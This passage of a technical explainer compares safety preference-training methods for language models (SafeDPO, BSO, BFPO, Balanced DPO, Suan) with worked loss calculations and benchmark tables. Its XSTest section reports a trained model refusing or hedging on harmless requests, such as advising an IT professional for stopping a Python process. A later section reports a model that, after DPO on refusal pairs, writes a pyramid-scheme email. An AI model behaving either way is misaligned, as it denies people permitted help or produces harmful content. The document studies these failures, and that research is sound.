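Swapping changes the direction of training, but a swapped pair has no more influence than any other. Kim and colleagues therefore add a margin, Δ (delta), that demands a wider gap between safe and unsafe answers. With y⁺, y⁻ and their safety labels now standing for the pair after relabelling, the loss is

**loss = −log σ( β × [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β × [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)] − (h⁻ − h⁺) × Δ )**

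The preferred answer is now always safe, so h⁺ is 0. If the rejected answer is unsafe, the last term subtracts Δ from the scaled gap. If both answers are safe, that term is 0 and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

In the earlier worked example, training on the cleaners pair produced a scaled gap of 2.2 and a loss of 0.105. With Δ at 10, the value in the main SafeDPO experiments, the same gap gives a loss of about 7.8. Reducing the loss to 0.105 again requires a gap of 12.2, or a log-probability movement of 122 points instead of 22 at β = 0.1. The pair also influences training for longer, because at a gap of 2.2 its weight is still above 0.999 with the margin, compared with about 0.1 under plain DPO.

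A very large margin keeps that weight close to 1 throughout training, which is much like removing the weighting that helps keep DPO stable. Kim and colleagues found that helpfulness got worse at Δ = 50 and that values up to 10 worked well.

The SafeDPO paper also proves that the margin doesn't change which model is best. The best model gives unsafe answers zero probability, so its gap between a safe and an unsafe answer is already infinite, and subtracting a margin of 10 doesn't change it. Real training never reaches that point, because a language model gives every answer some probability, however small. The theorem doesn't help a developer choose how large the margin should be.

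Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that the margin is a heuristic, because the original derivation doesn't produce it. They replace the infinite penalty with a finite one, C, so that the reward becomes r(x, y) − C × h. For the best model under this reward, the scaled gap between two answers is

scaled gap = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + C × (h⁻ − h⁺)

The annotators' helpfulness labels depend only on r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). Solving for that difference and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives

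loss = −log σ( scaled gap − C × (h⁻ − h⁺) )

which has the same form as the SafeDPO loss, with C where Δ was. The margin now has a meaning, as the amount of helpfulness it would take to outweigh harm. Unlike Δ in the original proof, C does affect which model is best, though at ordinary settings the effect of making it finite is tiny. With C at 10 and β at 0.1, the penalty divides the odds of an unsafe answer against a safe one by e¹⁰⁰.

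This derivation doesn't fully justify the margin that developers use in practice, because it applies to the annotators' original labels, whereas SafeDPO also swaps and discards pairs. Nguyen and colleagues explain the swap as a substitute for a very large C, since any penalty larger than the unsafe answer's lead in helpfulness would reverse the order. They then apply a moderate C to the swapped pairs and call the resulting objective a surrogate. Because safety enters that objective twice, the margin still seems to be partly a heuristic.

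Their own method, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), changes the shape of the loss. In SafeDPO the weight of a pair can't exceed 1, but in BSO it can keep growing for safe-over-unsafe pairs that the model still gets wrong. BSO scored higher than SafeDPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model of 3 billion, though its lead was smaller on Llama. The results depended heavily on the settings. On the Qwen model, the best value of C between 5 and 50 was 30, results worsened from 40 upwards, and both scores collapsed when the weights grew more steeply. All these scores come from PKU-SafeRLHF queries, so the effect on needless refusals is unknown.

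### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

Kim and colleagues trained and tested SafeDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a version of the dataset with about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. They compared it with Safe RLHF and three DPO runs: one using the helpfulness labels, one using the harmlessness labels, and a "filtered" run using the helpfulness labels but leaving out every pair whose preferred answer was unsafe. All the models in the table started from the same SFT model. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model and are scaled so that SFT is 0 and DPO on helpfulness labels is 10.

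| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless, by cost model | Harmless, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10 | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% |
| DPO, filtered | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% |

SafeDPO was the safest method by both measures. Training took about 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF and its two scoring models took nearly ten hours. Reference models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters gave similar results, with 95.5% to 97.9% of answers harmless.

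The helpfulness scores are harder to trust. When Kim and colleagues switched to an older reward model, very similar to the one Safe RLHF trains against, Safe RLHF scored 10 and SafeDPO only 1.3. Safe RLHF had apparently learned to produce answers that this kind of reward model scores highly.

The results differ again when people rate the answers. Five annotators rated two answers from each of three models to 100 test questions, and the table shows the share they considered safe and the share they considered helpful.

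| Training | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

By this measure, SafeDPO more than doubled safety and cut helpfulness by over 40%. Much of the drop in helpfulness comes from the instructions, which told annotators to call an answer helpful if it did what the user asked. In the pet example, the tactics for hiding abuse count as helpful but harmful, and the advice on coping with frustration counts as harmless but unhelpful. A model can't be both safe and helpful on such a question by that definition. In PKU-SafeRLHF, answers like the coping advice are often labeled helpful, which partly explains why the reward model ranked SafeDPO above SFT.

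GPT-4 also mixes helpfulness with safety when it scores answers. One user wanted to hack a smart toaster to burn someone's food. SafeDPO's answer suggested recipes that need no electrical appliances, and GPT-4 gave it 8 out of 10 for helpfulness under each of three scoring prompts. A long answer on how to break into the toaster scored between 1 and 4.

To separate helpfulness from safety, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare answers only where both were safe. GPT-5.1 rated SafeDPO's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 59.7% of cases, and more helpful than the answer from DPO trained on helpfulness labels in 62.1%. Excluding unsafe answers makes this better evidence that SafeDPO's safe answers are useful, although a judge biased towards caution could still favour the more cautious of two safe answers.

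### Over-refusal on XSTest

Many PKU-SafeRLHF queries are harmful, and caution is usually right on those, so XSTest is a better check on needless refusals. The next table adds SACPO, which trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, and its variant P-SACPO. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, and over-refusal includes partial refusals.

| Training | Harmless answers to unsafe questions | Over-refusal on safe questions |
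|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |
| SACPO | 86% | 2.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| P-SACPO | 84.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4% |
| DPO, filtered | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |

SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the 200 unsafe questions, but it fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 safe ones. When a user asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the model advised contacting an IT professional. It also warned that crushing an empty soda can may be dangerous and told the user to consult an adult if under 18. Its refusal to give Princess Leia's private email address is one of a few that are easier to defend, since Kim and colleagues point out that an invented address could belong to a real person.

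The researchers attribute the extra refusals to the strict safety rule, which could make a model cautious in borderline cases. But the rule doesn't forbid any safe answer, and the ideal model would still explain how to crush a can. A likelier cause is that the trained model has to infer which requests are dangerous from a limited set of pairs. The researchers' own examples fit this explanation, since they suggest that the model reacts to words such as "kill" and "crush".

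### Why filtering is not enough

Leaving out every pair with an unsafe preferred answer had little effect on safety here. The model trained on the filtered data gave harmless answers to only 26.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it was barely safer than SFT.

Filtering removes both the pairs that SafeDPO would discard and the ones it would swap. In every remaining pair, the preferred answer is safe and more helpful than the other. A model can fit all of those labels by favouring the more helpful answer and ignoring safety, and the filtered model's high helpfulness score suggests that it did roughly that. The swapped pairs are the only ones in which the safe answer is less helpful than the unsafe one. SafeDPO treats the detailed, harmful answer in these pairs as the rejected one, so training pushes the model away from text that DPO on helpfulness labels would have taught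 it to write.

The comparison is complicated because the filtered run had fewer pairs than SafeDPO and no margin. The margin explains only a small part of the difference. Adding a margin of 10 to the filtered run raised its harmless share by about 12 percentage points, to 62.1%, whereas SafeDPO without a margin was about as safe as Safe RLHF.

The margin matters much more for DPO on harmlessness labels. This method keeps pairs with two unsafe answers and makes the less harmful one more likely, which may be why it was less safe than SafeDPO. Adding a margin of 10 raised its share of harmless answers from 76.8% to 93.9%, close to SafeDPO's 97.2% in the same comparison. Kim and colleagues conclude that relabelling is the key to SafeDPO's safety. Their evidence supports this well for developers who start from helpfulness labels, but less well for those who already have labels for the safer answer.

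### A margin for each kind of harm

SafeDPO applies the same Δ to every safe-over-unsafe pair. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) argues that treating safety uniformly can produce a model that looks safe on average but remains relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. For example, a model might refuse almost all requests for help with violence but still write convincing scam emails.

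Cat-DPO treats safety in each category as a separate constraint with its own margin. While the model still produces unsafe answers in a category, that margin tightens, and training pushes harder on the category's pairs. Once the model's answers in the category are safe enough, the margin relaxes. Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier λ in a similar way, but it uses a single λ based on the average cost over all queries.

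Yang and colleagues tested the approach on two base models against six other preference-training methods. They report better overall helpfulness and harmlessness, and a smaller gap between the best and worst categories. The approach needs reliable category labels, however, and it may not be obvious which margin should apply in a dataset like PKU-SafeRLHF, where an answer can belong to several overlapping categories.

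### Ranking answers on safety and helpfulness together

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) ranks all answers on a single scale instead of discarding pairs with two unsafe answers. Safe and helpful answers come first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then unsafe and unhelpful ones, and finally unsafe and helpful ones. For a question about heroin, the best answer advises against the drug and suggests professional help. A bare warning comes second, a single sentence on how people usually take heroin comes third, and a detailed guide to buying it comes last.

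For each pair, BFPO sets a target for how far the two answers should move apart. Here y⁺ is always the more helpful answer, even if it is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues use 1 for safe, the reverse of SafeDPO's convention. With h = 1 for unsafe and the constants from their experiments, the target is

g = 0.5 − 1.5 × h⁺ + 0.5 × h⁻

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | SafeDPO | BFPO target |
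|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | Keep | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap | −1 |

A negative target means that the more helpful answer should become less likely relative to its partner. The loss is the squared distance from the target:

loss = ( [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)] − [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)] − g / τ )²

The constant τ (tau) plays the role of β. The experiments set it to 0.01, which makes the targets 100, 50, −50 and −100 points of log-probability. Widening the gap always lowers DPO's loss, but this loss rises again if the gap overshoots its target.

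Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 30,000 general helpfulness pairs and 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. After DPO on a plain mixture of the two, with the safer answer preferred in the safety pairs, the model gave harmless responses to only 39.7% of prompts meant to draw out harmful content, compared with 62.9% after DPO on the helpfulness data alone. BFPO raised this to 95.2% and scored 13.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of helpfulness, compared with 14.7 for DPO on the plain mixture. DPO on the safety data alone reached 96.9% harmless responses but scored only 4.3 on AlpacaEval. When asked for a Python loop, a model trained only on the safety data confirmed that Python has loops but wrote no code.

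It isn't clear how much BFPO gains from pairs with two unsafe answers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such pairs teach nothing useful, since both answers should end up with almost no probability. When Zhang and colleagues changed a constant so that the target for these pairs became zero, the harmless share fell only from 95.2% to 92.9%. That change also moved the other three targets. The share had a larger drop, to 88.8%, when they kept the changed constant and also drew examples at random from the combined datasets instead of taking equal numbers from each.

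## Falcon 11B: safety gains and general ability

SafeDPO and BFPO start by changing the labels or targets of the pairs. A developer can also leave the pairs alone and try different losses on them. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi did this in 2024 with the institute's own 11-billion-parameter model, Falcon 11B (*Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, 2025). They filtered PKU-SafeRLHF down to 47,077 pairs, each with a safer and a less safe answer, and trained the instruction-following version of Falcon on them eleven times, with a different loss each time.

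### Eleven losses on the same pairs

Most of the losses use the same gap between the two answers as DPO. SLiC stops widening the gap once its scaled value reaches 1, while IPO and BFPO set a target for it. Robust DPO corrects for an assumed share of wrong labels. ORPO has no reference model. It trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and adds a term that compares the two answers.

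NCA (noise contrastive alignment) scores each answer separately. With r⁺ and r⁻ for the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers, each multiplied by β, its loss is

loss = −log σ(r⁺) − ½ log σ(−r⁺) − ½ log σ(−r⁻)

The first term raises the log-probability of the preferred answer, and the second limits the rise. They balance at r⁺ = log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is a rise of 6.9 in log-probability at β = 0.1. NCA therefore penalises likelihood displacement, which DPO allows.

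Alami and colleagues tested safety with ALERT, a benchmark of about 14,000 harmful prompts and 31,000 adversarial ones that use tricks such as misleading prefixes and altered words. They scored the answers with Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta. The table shows seven of the twelve models and includes two of the tests of general ability. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

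| Loss | ALERT safety score | Attack success | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.42% | 45.60% | 0.387 | 0.012 |
| ORPO | 66.35% | 33.06% | – | – |
| NCA | 97.97% | 3.47% | 0.371 | 0.015 |
| DPO | 99.30% | 1.04% | 0.373 | 0.004 |
| SLiC | 99.84% | 0.44% | 0.360 | 0.002 |
| Robust DPO | 99.86% | 0.06% | 0.387 | 0.002 |
| IPO | 99.87% | 0.07% | 0.274 | 0.005 |

Every loss except ORPO brought the safety score above 95%, so the choice among the other ten mattered little by this measure.

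### Near-perfect safety without a test of over-refusal

Llama Guard labeled any answer outside six harmful categories "safe", so a refusal would pass, as would an irrelevant or garbled reply. As on AdvBench, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Alami and colleagues also found that average toxicity under adversarial instructions fell from over 0.6 to below 0.07, but refusing would lower that score too, because refusals aren't toxic. None of their benchmarks measured over-refusal.

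Among ten other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, the best safety score was 95.3% and the lowest attack success rate was 8.14%. The tuned Falcon models may really have been safer than all of these, or part of their lead may have come with needless refusals like SafeDPO's on XSTest.

The Falcon models still answered ordinary test questions, so they clearly didn't refuse everything. This is only weak evidence against over-refusal, because few questions in such tests resemble dangerous requests. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results for Qwen3-4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Training it to refuse directly raised over-refusal on XSTest from 0.8% to 32%, but its average score on four mathematics and science tests barely changed, from 74.47 to 74.29.

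### Reading Falcon's general-ability scores

The Falcon paper contradicts itself on general ability. The abstract and conclusion report a reduction, particularly in mathematics, but the results section describes performance as on par with the starting model.

The starting model solved only 1.2% of MATH problems, so its score could fall by at most 1.2 percentage points. Nine of the ten tuned models in the comparison, which leaves out ORPO, scored lower. This hints at a real decline, but the models all learned from the same pairs, so they aren't independent evidence. A model this weak at competition problems could also lose much of its ability at simpler arithmetic without a visible change in its MATH score. Scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, also had little room to fall, because Falcon began at 0.286 and guessing among four options gives 0.25.

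Scores on the other tests had more room to change. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the starting model scored 0.426 and the tuned models scored between 0.412 and 0.435. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, all ten tuned models scored slightly higher than the starting model. These results fit the claim that tuning preserved general ability.

Instruction following is the main exception. IPO lowered the IFEval score by 0.113, robust DPO left it unchanged, and the other eight losses lowered it by 0.007 to 0.036. IPO and robust DPO were almost equally safe, so improved safety alone can't explain the drop under IPO. The drop may be due as much to the settings as to the loss itself.

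Alami and colleagues recommend NCA as the best balance between safety and general ability. It beat the starting model on five of the six ability tests, but mostly by about 0.01, and its attack success rate was more than 50 times that of robust DPO.

### Newer tests with more room for a loss

A decline in general ability is easier to see in a stronger model. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with two models already trained to follow instructions. The table includes scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Attack success is measured on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

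| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 63.79% | 75.44% | 27.55% | 7.50% |
| DPO, safety labels | 57.78% | 62.55% | 22.85% | 5.67% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 60.47% | 59.97% | 22.26% | 57.32% |
| BFPO | 63.98% | 78.32% | 28.10% | 4.16% |
| NSPO | 63.64% | 76.42% | 27.10% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 71.71% | 81.65% | 74.80% | 13.83% |
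| DPO, safety labels | 71.35% | 80.67% | 74.27% | 18.33% |

DPO on the safety labels lowered Llama's GSM8K score by about 13 points, which is much better evidence of a loss in mathematics than anything in the Falcon study. But DPO on the helpfulness labels lowered the score even more and made the model far less safe, so learning to be safe can't fully explain the loss. Qwen kept nearly all of its ability but didn't become safer on HarmBench. BFPO, which mixes general helpfulness data into training, avoided the loss on Llama.

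NSPO is the method that Niu and colleagues propose. It uses reinforcement learning with safety scores from a classifier, and it restricts how training may change the model. Take a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix W. Let K hold the inputs that this layer receives on general tasks, and let Δ be the change that safety training makes to W. If ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer's output on those tasks stays the same. NSPO projects each update onto directions that approximately satisfy this condition, using 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. More examples protected ability better but left fewer directions for learning safety.

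Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to DPO in *SafeEvo*. In three pretrained models, they found groups of neurons, each under 1% of the total, that could produce refusals by themselves. During SFT on one of these models, the neurons in such a group gradually changed, and the overlap between successive checkpoints dropped from 98% to 78%. Yu and colleagues suggest that safety training also affects parameters that other abilities need.

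To test this, they allowed training to change only one of the groups. This lowered the average attack success rate by 6.47 percentage points more than ordinary DPO did. Across DPO and SFT, the restricted training kept 99.58% of the original ability and cut refusals of harmless queries by 58%. Training random groups of the same size gave worse results, which supports the explanation, because training fewer parameters could protect ability by itself.

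### The safety tax on reasoning models

Safety training can reduce performance more in models that reason at length before answering. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the "safety tax" on such a model as the drop in its reasoning performance after safety training.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive and Explicit safe* that SFT followed by DPO caused almost no loss of general ability in four reasoning models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. SFT taught the models to insert a short safety analysis between their reasoning and their answer when a query looked risky. For the DPO stage, each model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 queries designed to get around its safety training. A scoring rule ranked safe answers above unsafe ones and added points for a thorough analysis. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each query became a training pair if their scores differed enough.

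Averaged over the four models, harmful answers to direct requests fell from 16.22% to 5.70% after SFT and 3.63% after DPO. Over-refusal rose from 3.50% to 4.20%, then fell to 3.60%. The general score barely changed, from 0.7654 to 0.7637, but it covers science questions, reading comprehension and common sense, which demand much less reasoning than competition mathematics.

Chen and colleagues did test competition mathematics, but their main comparison has no DPO results. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on direct refusals, its score on AIME, a difficult competition, fell from 47.5% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's rose slightly. The source of the training answers may explain part of such losses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that SFT damaged reasoning more when the answers were less like what the model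 would write itself.

### Balanced DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, look for the problem inside each pair. They argue that a model may comprehend one answer better than the other and then overfit to it, memorising that answer instead of learning why one is preferable. They measure comprehension as mutual information:

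I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H(y | x) is the model's average uncertainty about each next token when it has the query, and H(y) is the same average without the query. A high value means the query makes the answer much easier to predict, which is narrower than comprehension in the everyday sense.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether imbalance matters by splitting 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs at the median difference in mutual information and running DPO on each half. The less balanced half produced a wider gap between preferred and rejected answers during training, but a less safe model. The effect was small, with a Mistral model trained on the more balanced half scoring 1.28 percentage points higher for safety on StrongREJECT, a test with harmful requests, and 4 points higher on the unsafe XSTest questions.

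Balanced DPO gives each answer its own weight:

λ⁺ = 2 × I(x, y⁻)^α / [ I(x, y⁺)^α + I(x, y⁻)^α ]

λ⁻ = 2 − λ⁺

loss = −log σ(λ⁺ × r⁺ − λ⁻ × r⁻)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scaled changes from the NCA loss, and α controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the preferred answer has a mutual information of 2 and the rejected one 1. With α at 1.5, the value in the main experiments, λ⁺ is about 0.52 and λ⁻ about 1.48. Training then puts less weight on favoring the preferred answer and more on discouraging the rejected one. The adjustment usually works this way for unsafe queries, where the safe answers tended to have higher mutual information.

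The weights also change how much each pair counts overall, so Zhao and colleagues multiply the loss by a correction factor that gives each pair the same influence it has under ordinary DPO. On a Qwen2 model, the weights alone raised the StrongREJECT score only from 84.03% to 85.30%, and adding the factor raised it to 92.01%.

The next table adds AdvGLUE, which tests language understanding on deliberately altered text, and HHH, which tests whether a model picks helpful, honest and harmless answers. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

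| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | AdvGLUE | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | None | 80.5 | 71.2 | 64.9 | 88.7 |
| | DPO | 84.0 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 86.9 |
| | Balanced DPO | 92.0 | 72.7 | 65.7 | 87.8 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 47.1 | 39.0 | 63.6 | 94.6 |
| | DPO | 70.3 | 39.8 | 60.7 | 88.7 |
| | Balanced DPO | 73.5 | 38.7 | 60.4 | 90.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | None | 67.5 | 16.1 | 42.4 | 92.8 |
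| | DPO | 78.9 | 16.6 | 41.7 | 94.6 |
| | Balanced DPO | 85.6 | 16.5 | 41.2 | 95.5 |

Balanced DPO was safer than DPO on all three models, with little loss in mathematics, but Mistral lost about 3 points on AdvGLUE and 4 on HHH. The starting models scored only about 5% on a fourth ability test, the factual questions of SimpleQA, so it has the same weakness as MATH in the Falcon study. Zhao and colleagues used XSTest's unsafe questions but not its safe ones, so some of the safety gain could again come from needless refusals.

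### Safer answers in worse prose

Knowledge and mathematics tests mostly check whether an answer is correct, so they can miss a decline in writing quality. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) measured writing quality directly in *Patching LLMs Like Software*. They froze the model's weights and trained a "patch", a sequence of 50 artificial tokens placed before every query. In each training pair, the preferred answer came from a safer model and the rejected one from the model that needed the patch.

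DPO alone made the answers less toxic, but their perplexity rose sharply. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and a very high value often means the text is incoherent. SFT alone kept the text fluent but left toxicity close to its original level, and the model still ranked the safe answer above the unsafe one only about 50% of the time, which is chance level. SFT followed by DPO made the answers safer and kept them reasonably fluent.

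The two-stage patch cut the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic response from Llama 2 in 25 attempts from 99.2% to 12.5%, while perplexity rose only from 8.67 to 10.85. On Llama 3, toxicity fell less, to 45.8%, and perplexity rose from 8.04 to 14.40, well above the safer model's 9.54. So the SFT stage limits the damage but does not always prevent it, at least for a patch this small.

The DPO loss does not directly reward fluent text. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) makes the same point about Hausa. In that paper, SFT made refusals more fluent but left one model refusing 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%.

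Falcon had also gone through SFT before preference tuning, which may have helped it keep most of its measured ability. However, SFT does not guarantee this, since Cherednichenko and Klypa saw answer quality fall under DPO in models they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

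## Suan: why the preferred answer can become less likely

One possible reason for that fall in quality is likelihood displacement, in which training meant to favour the preferred answer makes it less likely. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' likelihoods. A model can widen that gap while both answers become less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected answer falls further.

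Return to the pair about household cleaners, with the safe answer at −60 and the unsafe answer at −50 under the reference model, and β at 0.1. Suppose training moves them to −65 and −77:

1. Change for the safe answer: −65 − (−60) = −5
2. Change for the unsafe answer: −77 − (−50) = −27
3. Difference between the changes: −5 − (−27) = 22
4. Scaled gap: 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, for a loss of 0.105

The loss is the same as when the safe answer rose to −58 and the unsafe one fell to −70. But the safe answer is now about 150 times (e⁵) less likely than before training.

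### Where the lost probability goes

If these two answers become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Two exact wordings have very little probability to begin with, so that shift is small. The bigger concern is that similar answers depend on the same parameters, so training that makes one refusal less likely can also make many others like it less likely.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured these changes in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. On average, log-probability fell by 11.90 for preferred answers, 26.35 for rejected answers and 27.55 for unrelated answers, but rose by 5.85 for the model's most likely output. Training concentrated probability on whatever the model already favoured, which may not be a good answer.

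*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to the updates that make rejected answers less likely. Mouiche and Bahi's remedy weakens those updates once a rejected answer is very improbable. With this change, preferred answers rose by about 1.2 instead of falling, but the gap between the answers grew by only about 8.5 points instead of 14.45.

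Pairs can also interfere with one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In training on many pairs together, updates from one pair also affected related answers in others. For example, lowering the probability of a rejected refusal about bleach could also lower the probability of a similar refusal that another pair marks as preferred.

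### When training to refuse produces harmful answers

Interference between pairs can't be the only cause, because Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found displacement when they trained on a single query with one-word answers. They call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

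Training Llama 3 to favour "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as "yes". Training a small OLMo model to favour "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" gained about 0.40 in the first five steps. This shift towards "Yes" was temporary, and by step 25 most of the probability had moved to other forms of "no".

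Their explanation starts with the vector a model stores for each token. A token's score depends on how well its vector lines up with the model's internal state at that point. Training on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the scores of other tokens whose vectors line up with that direction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents negation. The direction is (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). Its dot product with each vector gives the change in score, which is −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". The score for "No" falls less than the score for "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" rises. Real training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which directly helps "No".

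For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the internal states. With S⁺ for the sum of the states along the preferred answer and S⁻ for the sum along the rejected one, it is

similarity score = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

A higher score predicts more displacement. On a general preference dataset, the ranking by this score matched the ranking by displacement in all three models tested, whereas comparing the wording of the two answers predicted almost nothing.

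Two refusals of the same request are often very similar. To test how this similarity affects safety, Razin and colleagues had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each write two answers to unsafe queries from SORRY-Bench. Both models had already been trained to refuse some requests. A refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied, and a reward model chose between two answers of the same kind. For more than 70% of the queries, both answers were refusals.

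After DPO, Gemma refused 54.8% of the training queries, down from 80.5%, and Llama refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. The drops on held-out queries were similar. One query asked for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were nearly identical refusals, but after training on them, it wrote the email.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores reversed the effect and increased refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented refusals from dropping, but it raised them less than filtering did. Both models became safer in the filtered run even though the log-probability of the preferred answers still fell, by 45.7 on Gemma and 27.7 on Llama. So displacement alone doesn't make a model unsafe, and the outcome depends on which answers become more likely. SafeDPO keeps pairs of two safe answers, and this experiment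 is a reason for caution when both are refusals.

### Suan's two terms

Filtering changes the data. In September 2026, Cherednichenko and Klypa proposed changing the loss instead. Their method, Suan, has a preference term and a reference term:

preference term = −log σ( log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) + τ )

reference term = log cosh( ½ × [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)] ) + log cosh( ½ × [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

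**loss = preference term + β × reference term**

The function log cosh is 0 at 0 and soon rises almost linearly on either side. The main experiments use τ = 1 and β = 0.1.

The preference term doesn't involve the reference model, so it depends on which answer the model currently finds more likely. It pushes the two answers apart with a weight of

σ( log π(y⁻ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x) − τ )

For the cleaners pair, with the safe answer at −60 and the unsafe one at −50, this weight is 0.9999. If the two values were swapped, it would be about 0.00002. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 in both cases, because the model being trained still matches the reference model. Cherednichenko and Klypa expect Suan to reduce over-refusal by giving less weight to pairs that are already in the right order.

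One weakness of Suan is that total log-probabilities depend on length. At an average of −1 per token, a 60-token safe answer totals −60 and a 20-token harmful one totals −20. Suan would treat this pair as badly ranked, even though the two answers are equally likely per token. DPO doesn't start with this bias, since it compares each answer's log-probability with its value before training.

The reference term pulls both answers back towards their original log-probabilities. The pull on an answer y is β times

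σ( log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ) − ½

which always lies between −½ and ½. A squared penalty would pull harder the further an answer moved, and could come to dominate training.

The next table compares the two losses for the cleaners pair.

| Situation | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | DPO loss | Suan loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −50 | 0.693 | 9.00 |
| Safe answer rises | −58 | −70 | 0.105 | 0.97 |
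| Both answers fall | −65 | −77 | 0.105 | 1.46 |
| Lowest Suan loss | −54 | −56 | 0.263 | 0.51 |

Suan penalises cases where both answers become less likely, whereas DPO treats them the same as cases where the safe answer becomes more likely. Unlike DPO, Suan also has a stopping point. If the two log-probabilities could move independently, its loss would be lowest when the safe answer's had risen by 6 points and the unsafe answer's had fallen by 6.

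In a real network, the probabilities of the two answers can't change independently. The pull towards the reference model is also weak, at most 0.05 with these settings, so Suan discourages displacement without ruling it out. When Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked the probability of the preferred answers during training on Gemma 2, they found that these answers became much less likely under DPO and SafeDPO, but not under Suan.

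Suan adds its offset τ to the gap, which relaxes what training requires of a pair, whereas SafeDPO subtracts its margin Δ, which makes the requirement stricter. Suan therefore treats two equally likely answers as if the preferred one were already 1 point ahead, so the pair's weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5.

### Tests on eight base models

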